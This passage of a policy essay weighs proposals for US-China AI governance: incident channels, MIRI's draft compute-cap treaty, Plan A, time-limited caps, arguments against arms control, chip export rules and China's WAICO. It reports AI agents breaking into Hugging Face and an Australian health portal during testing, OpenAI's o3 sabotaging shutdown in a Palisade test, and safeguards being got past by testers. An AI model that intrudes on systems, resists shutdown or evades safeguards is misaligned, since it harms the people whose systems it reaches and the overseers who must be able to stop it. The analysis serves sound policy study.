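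The hardest part is deciding what to leave out. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A useful first message could be short. The sender would report that an AI system was involved, which Chinese networks it had reached, whether its operator had stopped it, and whom to call. The Chinese technicians would soon want more detail, especially about the weakness the agents had exploited, so they could look for it elsewhere. If nobody had repaired that weakness yet, describing it would give them a way into American hospitals too. The two governments would do better to settle such questions beforehand, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that any reporting standard must specify who receives which information.

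### Whether a channel changes anything

A sceptic can object that none of this changes what developers or armies do. The agents would still break in, and the two governments would just hear about it sooner.

Supporters mostly reply that little more is possible. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He argued that China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes any larger bargain difficult. He still values the dialogue as a way for each government to understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of CSET would settle for a conversation about how each country sees the danger and what it can do within its own system. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

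A better reply is that a working channel would push both governments to make their companies report incidents, because neither can warn the other about incidents it never hears of. That would change behaviour at home, and it would test how firmly the US administration holds to voluntary rules. Xiao's argument about misread accidents also holds even if no developer changes anything, since a government that knows an intrusion was a mistake has less reason to retaliate.

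The claim that small steps lead to larger ones has weaker support. The Geneva talks did not produce a regular dialogue, and the two governments were still agreeing to start one two years later. The incident channel has survived a new round of chip controls, though nobody has yet had to use it in public. If Washington and Canberra had had such a channel in 2026, Australian officials might have learned sooner whose agent was in their health data portal, but the channel would not have kept the agent out.

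## The case for verified limits on the most capable systems

An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Some researchers consider that too late for the worst kind of loss of control, in which an AI system becomes so capable that nobody can stop it. They want states to set binding limits on how capable AI systems become, with each side able to check that the others comply.

Supporters of these limits argue that the danger begins before a model is released. A frontier developer trains a model, tests it and uses it inside the company before anyone outside sees it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in such a test. Shared tests also come late, because testers need a finished model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can reliably predict a model's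 abilities before training it. If a government waits for a test to reveal a dangerous ability, a company will already have created it. The government must then police every use of that model as well as the training of new ones, which requires far more intrusive checks.

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Two of its senior figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and his colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and that no government would tolerate such odds from a nuclear plant. They do not ask governments to accept the book's stronger claim.

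Those odds are opinions about the danger, not about how to avert it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's reasoning into separate claims and finds that Yudkowsky and Soares argue two of them far less fully than the rest: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that states need it now. The MIRI draft supplies some of the missing argument.

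### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The later MIRI draft is much more detailed, with fifteen articles and commentary.

The United States and China would sign first and form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The council would decide by consensus, so either founder could block a change. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore want every country to join, and expect that American and Chinese influence would bring in nearly all of them.

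The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit 100 to 1,000 times lower than the range in which the Strategic Foresight Group would require testing. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a mid-sized language model would need permission from both Washington and Beijing.

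Within 120 days, governments would also have to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner who stayed within the limit could do little harm unobserved.

A cap on computation would weaken every year, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap in four years would match one that takes about 80 times as much computation today. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific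 uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

Each government would have to punish researchers who broke these rules. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in the restricted fields, track their jobs and place auditors in risky organisations. The MIRI team thinks this is feasible because the top companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, although some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The team concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to find.

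A country that broke the rules would first face sanctions, more monitoring or the loss of its chips. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries that never signed would face the same measures, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first, and others could still use force if it went on to develop superintelligence.

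The commentary cites the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but both founding members of the proposed council do, and an American president is unlikely to bomb a data centre in Guizhou. As written, the proposal also requires the council to agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected site at short notice, so each founder could veto an inspection of itself. The military clauses would mainly frighten weaker states. Between Washington and Beijing, the agreement would depend on intelligence services and on how much each government feared the technology.

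Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for all this does not exist, and they outline a path in stages. The first stage is joint declarations and research on verification, the second is secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and the caps come only after that. The incident channel of September 2026 would fit the second stage. For the next year or two, then, MIRI's researchers would ask the two governments for much the same things as Chan or Knight and Singer would.

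The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a more modest version that leaves open whether limits will follow. It wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. It points to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

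### Plan A: pacing instead of stopping

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a different proposal, called Plan A, in July 2026. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan is written as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the story, an alarmed US president proposes a joint regime to China in the late 2020s. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, both countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. A contributor to the project describes the later steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that both can audit. From the early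 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba train more capable models again, under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate.

In the mid-2030s they stop advancing AI systems at about the level of the most gifted humans. They use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

MIRI's researchers consider that last step a gamble. They argue that early systems of this kind may be too weak to solve alignment, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. Plan A argues that guards, slow data connections and constant monitoring by other AI systems should contain a system as capable as a human genius, though not a superintelligence. Isolation failed in the Hugging Face case, which is a reason for caution. A purpose-built facility would be much more secure than OpenAI's test, but the systems inside it would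 also be much more capable.

The AI Futures Project rejects a permanent halt because it does not expect one to last. Astral Codex Ten adds two reasons. First, the project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest might reach a decisive advantage after more than a decade. Second, chips and methods would keep improving until a university laboratory could train a dangerous model. MIRI would ban the research behind those improvements, but the AI Futures Project fears that stopping it entirely could require authoritarian measures.

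Plan A's ending would be difficult for either government to accept. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, governments give those systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. That would reverse the Lima understanding. Negotiators could drop this step and keep the rest of the plan.

Another gap is how the two sides would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains how to make all computing visible to governments but contains no decision procedures. Their absence matters more for a moving ceiling than for a fixed one, because each increase needs a new agreement, and a country that is catching up will want increases at different times from one that is ahead.

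### How a limit could end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that people who propose limits have given little attention to how those limits would end. Finke imagines China and the NATO countries signing a cap on training computation, and asks what should have to happen before they raise it.

How long a limit should last depends on its purpose. Finke lists several possible aims: preventing autonomous AI from escaping control or even causing extinction, protecting military deterrence, preventing catastrophic misuse such as an engineered pandemic, and avoiding economic harm such as mass unemployment. The paper doesn't set a separate duration for each aim, but the tests it discusses suggest that the durations would differ greatly.

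A limit against misuse could end when models withstand determined efforts to make them produce harmful material. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to break a system, and none broke it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

To guard against loss of control, the signatories might keep limits in place until they have a mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, or a complete account of the concepts inside a model that produce its answers. Nobody has either for a frontier model, so nobody can say when those limits would end. Governments could draw up plans to deal with large-scale job losses much sooner. A limit meant to protect nuclear deterrence might have to last as long as the rivalry does.

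Two governments could therefore agree to the same cap for different reasons and later disagree about whether it had worked. An American administration worried about hackers might want to lift the cap once models were hard to misuse, while a Chinese government worried about losing human control of AI would see no reason to lift it.

Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the real danger, how much sovereignty they leave to states, how easily everyone can verify them, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. No condition does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection to safety. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence about the more powerful models that the cap has prevented, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could stage an accident. A panel of experts might track the danger better, but governments would hesitate to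 let it overrule them.

As a compromise, the paper recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest build-out of a frontier data centre has taken.

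| | What it limits | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | No fixed term; possibly decades | The council agrees that the danger has passed, for example after years of success in alignment research |
| Plan A | The capability of new models, under a rising ceiling | Until about 2040 | The two governments raise the ceiling in steps as they come to trust the systems |
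| Five-year limit | Computation used in training | Five years, with an optional two more | The signatories agree on conditions for raising the cap, or let it lapse |

The five-year limit requires the least of governments, so it is the easiest to imagine them signing. Its weakness is that it ends if governments can't agree on conditions. After seven years, a government that wanted to race again could end the limit just by rejecting every condition proposed.

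### Whether China would join

MIRI has collected evidence that Beijing might be interested. Its three-page memo from July 2026, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, has twelve entries, seven of them about official statements or documents that the Chinese government issued or signed. Xi said in Shanghai that month that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

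These senior figures' remarks support the memo's claim that China is willing to discuss global rules, but they do not show that it would accept a cap. None of the official statements quoted in the memo mentions a limit on training, foreign inspectors in data centres or a ban on research. Several name the United Nations as the proper forum, while MIRI's own draft gives control to a two-member council. Two months after the memo, Beijing publicly opposed a slowdown.

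The Chinese scientists go much further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people and called for attention to "existential risks". Both are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which MIRI describes as China's AI safety institute.

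Their positions give them a hearing in Beijing, and they could explain the technical case to Chinese negotiators, but they cannot commit the government. Anyone could assemble an equally impressive set of American quotations. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These quotations don't show that the White House is ready to sign, and the Chinese scientists' statements are no better evidence of Xi's intentions. A Chinese offer to give advance notice of large training runs, or to let foreigners inspect one data centre, would be much better evidence because Beijing would be giving something up.

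The AI Futures Project relies on China's interests instead. Astral Codex Ten explains that Beijing has similar fears and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. This is plausible, but it assumes that Chinese leaders think they are losing. If they expect to catch up, as McGuire argues, they have less reason to want a tie.

### Who would be ahead

One objection to limits is that they would lock in the lead of whoever was ahead when they began. The MIRI draft reduces this problem by setting its cap below the current frontier, so that nobody could use new training to pull further ahead. The draft lists the loss of the American lead as a drawback. But American companies could keep running their better models, and Finke puts the American lead at around seven months.

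Chips raise a more serious difficulty for China. Under the draft, sales of AI chips between members would be approved by default, which would ease the American export controls that Beijing resents. But chipmaking machines would need the council's unanimous consent, and the draft would restrict research into better chip manufacturing. China could buy more chips but might have to depend on foreign factories for as long as the agreement lasted.

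Plan A is more generous to the country in second place, and Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Washington would reject it for that reason. China would gain access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. But Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment.

Supporters reply that, under the plan, safe AI would bring such rapid growth that both countries would be far richer than today. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor. As the planners recognise, though, this growth could still change the countries' relative power. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the United States would be nine times larger after a decade. The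 plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to jointly monitored zones, which the two governments would also have to negotiate.

MIRI replies that a lead is worthless if it ends in a system that nobody can control. This argument would answer Friedman if both leaders believed it, but a president who calls AI "almost completely good" has little reason to give up the lead.

### If the agreement collapses

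A limit that ended suddenly could also start a faster race than the one it stopped. Factories would have kept making chips while the limit was in force, and Finke notes that developers who expected a fixed term to expire could use the time to prepare. Companies might then jump to models far larger than any they had handled before.

The proposals try to prevent this in different ways. MIRI's council could cap yearly chip production, and a country would have to disable its chips when it left. Finke would raise the limit gradually. Under Plan A, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, computing capacity built since the deal would be destroyed if the deal broke down. The United States and China would each hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or they would build the centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in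 Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone.

Kill switches might work if both sides installed them early. But they would let a rival, or a hacker who stole the codes, shut down computers that banks and hospitals had come to rely on. They also would not erase what researchers had learned. Since Plan A gives both countries access to the best algorithms, its collapse could leave them closer in capability than before, with each more afraid that the other would build more powerful systems first.

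However, the race is already under way without an agreement. A limit that later collapsed would do net harm if developers ended up with more chips and better methods but no better understanding of alignment. The world could still be safer than if nobody had signed, provided developers had used the time to learn how to control their systems. MIRI's draft restricts research that makes AI more capable, but it leaves most alignment work until after the caps are in force. An agreement that might last only five years would have to fund that work from the first day.

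## The case for keeping the lead and refusing joint limits

Both MIRI and the AI Futures Project want the United States to give up some of its advantage in return for a safer world. Opponents of arms control think this is a bad trade because they expect China only to pretend to comply while the United States keeps its word. They would rather deny China the best chips and models and let American companies advance as fast as they can.

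Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They claim that nobody can define a workable limit on AI, that China would break one anyway, and that an American lead is the better protection. Each claim needs separate evidence. For example, China might well cheat on a treaty even if an American lead made nobody safer.

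### Can anyone define a limit?

Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. An arms inspector can count missiles and compare the total with an agreed number. A single AI model, in their example, can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a phishing campaign at noon and help design a protein in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Countries compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these suits inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, after a conversation with one of them.)

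The example works well against bans on particular uses or on dangerous abilities that come bundled with useful ones. It is less convincing against a limit on computation, because chips are physical objects that governments can count, as the US government now does. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on how much computing power a data centre abroad may provide to Chinese companies before its chip suppliers need a licence. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure used in US export law, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

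Dodge and Hochberg would presumably call this a control on inputs rather than arms control, but MIRI's cap on training also applies to an input. The important difference is that Washington can enforce its own rule without China's consent, whereas a joint cap would rely on Beijing to police Chinese laboratories. Dodge and Hochberg's objection to a cap on computation is therefore mostly about trust.

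### Would China keep its word?

In the United States, courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies. In China the Communist Party stands above the law, so Dodge and Hochberg expect it to sign limits and then make sure Chinese laboratories ignore them. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on nuclear agreements. They also think China favours arms control because it is behind in models and hardware and would gain if everyone else slowed down.

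That last point is hard to reconcile with Beijing's opposition to the slowdown that American companies called for in September. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation at the Geneva talks in 2024, offers a possible explanation in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He says Beijing may see American alarm as an opportunity to sell Chinese models around the world while the United States works through its doubts. If so, China would gain most from a slowdown that bound only the United States, and a joint limit would appeal to it much less.

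Center's memory of Geneva supports the distrust. Knight and Singer blamed mismatched delegations, but Center says the Chinese side chose not to take the risks seriously and sought geopolitical advantage. He also says that more Chinese researchers have since come to take the dangers seriously, and that the leadership now talks about them more openly.

Dodge and Hochberg's evidence of recent evasion concerns American export controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading manufacturers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of public tender documents found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. China never agreed to those controls, so it breaks no promise by evading them. The cases do show that chips are hard to track, but that is a problem for Dodge and Hochberg's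 own policy as well as for a treaty. They concede that enforcement is leaky, and Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions that some of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

The risk of cheating matters more when a cheat would gain more. It is a strong argument against MIRI's cap on training runs, because a secret run above the cap could put China ahead. It is a much weaker argument against the guidelines Chan proposes to stop AI from giving terrorists dangerous help, because Beijing would gain nothing from a Chinese chatbot that taught a terrorist group to make a pathogen.

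### Does a lead protect against misuse?

Bessent's argument for keeping the lead is about misuse. He argues that the lead is the best defence against hackers using Chinese models. The Reuters report of his November interview in The Straits Times does not name any attack.

The published cases mostly involve American models. The hackers in Anthropic's 2025 report worked for China but used Claude. Dodge and Hochberg cite that campaign as proof of Beijing's bad faith, although it also shows that attackers like to use the leader's products. The Greek outlet Proto Thema, summarising an Economist editorial, mentions two more cases that Anthropic found on its own systems. Mali's intelligence services allegedly built a mass surveillance system, and Houthi rebels in Yemen allegedly used Anthropic's software in developing ballistic missiles. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian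 health portal ran on OpenAI's models, though nobody had told them to attack.

The public evidence gives Bessent no good reason to treat misuse mainly as a Chinese problem, but it does not prove him wrong. American companies publish reports of misuse because they can watch their own servers, while the developer of a Chinese model cannot see what a hacker does with a downloaded copy. The US government's tests of DeepSeek also suggest that some Chinese models have been worse at resisting malicious requests. Bessent may also have seen classified evidence.

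A lead could still help defenders. If an American company is first to build a model that finds flaws in software, others can repair those flaws before a rival's model finds them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, including one 27 years old. Dodge and Hochberg note that independent reviewers had checked only about 198 by hand. Anthropic first gave the model to a chosen group of defenders. Dodge and Hochberg say this only delayed the offensive capability, but a delay helps if people use it to install the repairs. Finke estimates the American lead at perhaps seven months. Many banks would probably install the repairs in that time, but many hospitals with old equipment would not.

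Meanwhile, the lead does not stop attackers from using American models. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release. The department reportedly acted because researchers at Amazon had got past the models' safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg doubt that any frontier model could meet such a standard, since all are fairly easy to trick. If they are right, a longer American lead also gives hackers better tools, unless companies restrict who can use the models. Defenders probably have even less of an advantage in biology, because vaccines take much longer to make and distribute than software fixes.

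### Does a lead protect against loss of control?

Being ahead does not give a developer control over its own systems. If more capable models are harder to control, the leader will face the problem first, and the break-in at Hugging Face did begin at one of the leading American companies.

Dodge and Hochberg also cite a test by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, of whether models would let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it had. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that such tests are contrived, but the results lead them to suggest that any arms control framework must treat models as potential agents in their own right. They then recommend going as quickly as possible, without explaining how speed would help an American company stop a model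 that resisted it. They write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, which may be true of a rival's hacking tool but is little help if the better AI is the one that has escaped.

A more careful argument for the lead is that it gives a country time for safety work. A country seven months ahead can use three of them for testing and still be in front, while a country level with its rival may not dare. But this only works if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead. The White House has so far refused, although it says that America is well ahead. Washington could combine tight chip controls with slower and more careful training at home, since the controls would hold China back without America having to speed up. Neither Bessent nor Dodge and Hochberg propose this.

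### Chip controls and safety talks in the same week

McGuire wants the United States to keep its lead in AI and still talk to China. Before the Beijing summit in May, he published an article whose title recommended "Targeted Dialogue, Maximum Pressure". According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), he argued that Beijing's AI policy comes mainly from fear of falling further behind the United States, not from fear of what terrorists or criminals might do with a model. After the summit, he complained in NOTUS's *What Will Be the Main Long-Term Impact of the Trump-Xi Summit* that the truce over export controls was "profoundly favorable to China".

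This helps explain his view, reported by VOA, that the relationship may not be able to support much more than the September results. The concession Beijing wants most is access to chips, which he would not offer.

The November chip rule put this combination into practice. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it (BIS, 2026). Bessent's department thus drafted the restriction while he was leading the AI talks with China. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

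The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access to advanced computing closes a gap in earlier controls, which blocked many chip shipments to China but left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips abroad. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a set ceiling. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat missing information as a warning sign. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres already serving such customers above the ceiling have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced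 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies.

All this is close to what Dodge and Hochberg asked for in July, though it may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals.

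BIS presents the rule as a way to stop companies evading existing controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said more directly in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help protect America's lead in the AI race. Beijing sees the rule the same way. China's Commerce Ministry said it departed from the two leaders' consensus, threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, and called for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The American side had kept chips out of the AI talks, so the two governments evidently disagree about what that consensus covers.

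Beijing had reacted in much the same way a month earlier, when Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry condemning the order, then urging the United States to make good use of the AI dialogue. So far, China has protested against each new restriction but stayed in the talks. This supports McGuire's view that pressure and limited dialogue can coexist. It is weaker evidence that pressure could coexist with a binding limit, because Beijing gives up almost nothing by staying in the talks.

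The rule's timing may also have little to do with American strategy. Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments.

### Reassuring a rival without giving up the lead

A large lead creates a danger that Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would soon let the United States threaten their state's survival, they might attack first. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how Washington could lower that risk while keeping its technology. By restraint they mean a believable commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, rather than a commitment to slow development.

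A simple promise would not reassure Beijing much, because an aggressive American government would make the same promise. Patell and Guest show the problem with a game in which one state is about to gain overwhelming power and its rival must decide whether to attack first. If an aggressive government would gain *V* from domination and lose *m* by breaking its promise, it will keep the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If domination is worth 100 and the damage to its reputation is 30, the government breaks the promise and gains 70 overall. Spending money in advance to prove good intentions does not help, because the money is gone whatever the government does next, and it still gains more from domination than from restraint.

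The penalty therefore has to be huge and fall only on a government that breaks its word. AI makes this harder to arrange, because a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. A later president might also want different things from the one who made the promise.

Patell and Guest's more practical measures would mostly limit the president's freedom and secrecy. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and earlier notice of covert action. The Pentagon could stop using the exemption that lets it hide some secret programmes from all but a few members of Congress. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Patell and Guest think none of these would be enough alone, though several together might be. They also warn that new rules for AI weapons could lead China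 to expect such weapons, and so speed up the race.

A stronger measure would be to house many American AI chips in a country the United States does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad similarly depend on other people's permission, and the November rule shows how easily they can lose it. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

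There is more hope if Chinese leaders remain unsure whether AI can bring overwhelming power, whether the United States will get that power first, and whether it would use it against China. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. American officials could easily start by dropping the Action Plan's language about "unchallenged" dominance, which makes the threat sound more certain than it is.

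This kind of restraint would not stop a terrorist from misusing a model. Its most ambitious version would also require American models to refuse their own government's orders to attack, which depends on solving part of the control problem. Patell and Guest point out that developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably, and that China would find it very hard to check whether they had done so.

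## The case for institutions open to all states

Brazil would have no vote under MIRI's draft agreement, and it had none on the American chip rule of November 2026, although both apply to it. China's government and many developing countries object to such arrangements. They argue that every state should have a seat where governments deal with dangers that can affect every state, and that safety rules must not become a way to keep technology from countries that lack it.

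UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. His complaint has some support in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), for which a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

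### Safety rules and access to technology

Chinese Premier Li Qiang made the second argument in Shanghai in 2025, when he warned delegates, many from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly" (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). A year later Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Beijing has an interest in saying so, because American chip controls are aimed mainly at China.

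Other governments have their own reasons. Pakistan presents its support for China's new organisation as a way to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026). Kazakhstan does not make the core technology it wants to use, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence."

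India has pursued access to AI mostly at home and through the United States. Its government rents out tens of thousands of advanced chips to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. India hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and centred the programme on spreading AI's benefits. During the summit it also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and supply chains. It has not joined China's organisation, so wanting access does not automatically lead a country to align with China.

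The fear of being denied access has some basis. When Washington put Anthropic's newest models under export control in June 2026, foreign customers were among those who lost access to them. Three of the five countries named in the November chip rule (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) had signed up to China's organisation in July.

Access can also conflict with protection against misuse. Downloading an open-weight model protects a clinic in Nairobi from being cut off by a foreign government, but it also means that nobody can take the model away from a terrorist. Governments that fear losing access have good reason to prefer downloads to a service on American servers. To get them to give up downloads, a safety agreement would need to offer something in return, such as guaranteed service on terms that the US government could not change at short notice.

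### What the World AI Cooperation Organization can do

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement that sets up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by November Xinhua gave the total as 38. The first 37 do not include the United States, any other G7 member, any EU member or India.

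SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists three priorities for WAICO: training people and supporting joint research in developing countries, matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. The day after the signing, Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. One of its stated purposes is to address AI risks collectively. The organisation's functions include coordinating members' governance rules and technical standards and encouraging an open-source ecosystem, and it may deal only with civilian AI. None of the functions Magliveras lists would let it inspect a data centre, test a model before release, demand a developer's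 records or punish a member. A post on the legal site Völkerrechtsblog had proposed a version of WAICO with authority to monitor compliance, but the states that signed in Shanghai created a much weaker organisation.

A council of all members will decide by consensus where it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting, with two-thirds of members present. If all 38 signatories ratify, 26 would make a quorum and as few as 18 votes could pass a decision. Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually produce binding principles without a new treaty. These could apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba, but not to OpenAI or Anthropic, since the United States is not a member. The organisation would therefore matter for frontier risks if Beijing allowed it to examine Chinese models, though nothing in its announced programme suggests that Beijing will.

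The WAICO agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so the organization may start with very few full members. China's legislature approved it first, in early November, and the Russian government accepted it later that month, as the Russian news channel Vesti reported. Magliveras warns that WAICO's future will be in doubt if the others do not follow.

China has not moved its most sensitive AI business to the open organisation. Two months after the signing, it agreed to the incident channel with the United States alone. China seems to treat the organisation as a place for training, trade and standards, and the United States as its partner for emergencies.

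### The UN panel and dialogue

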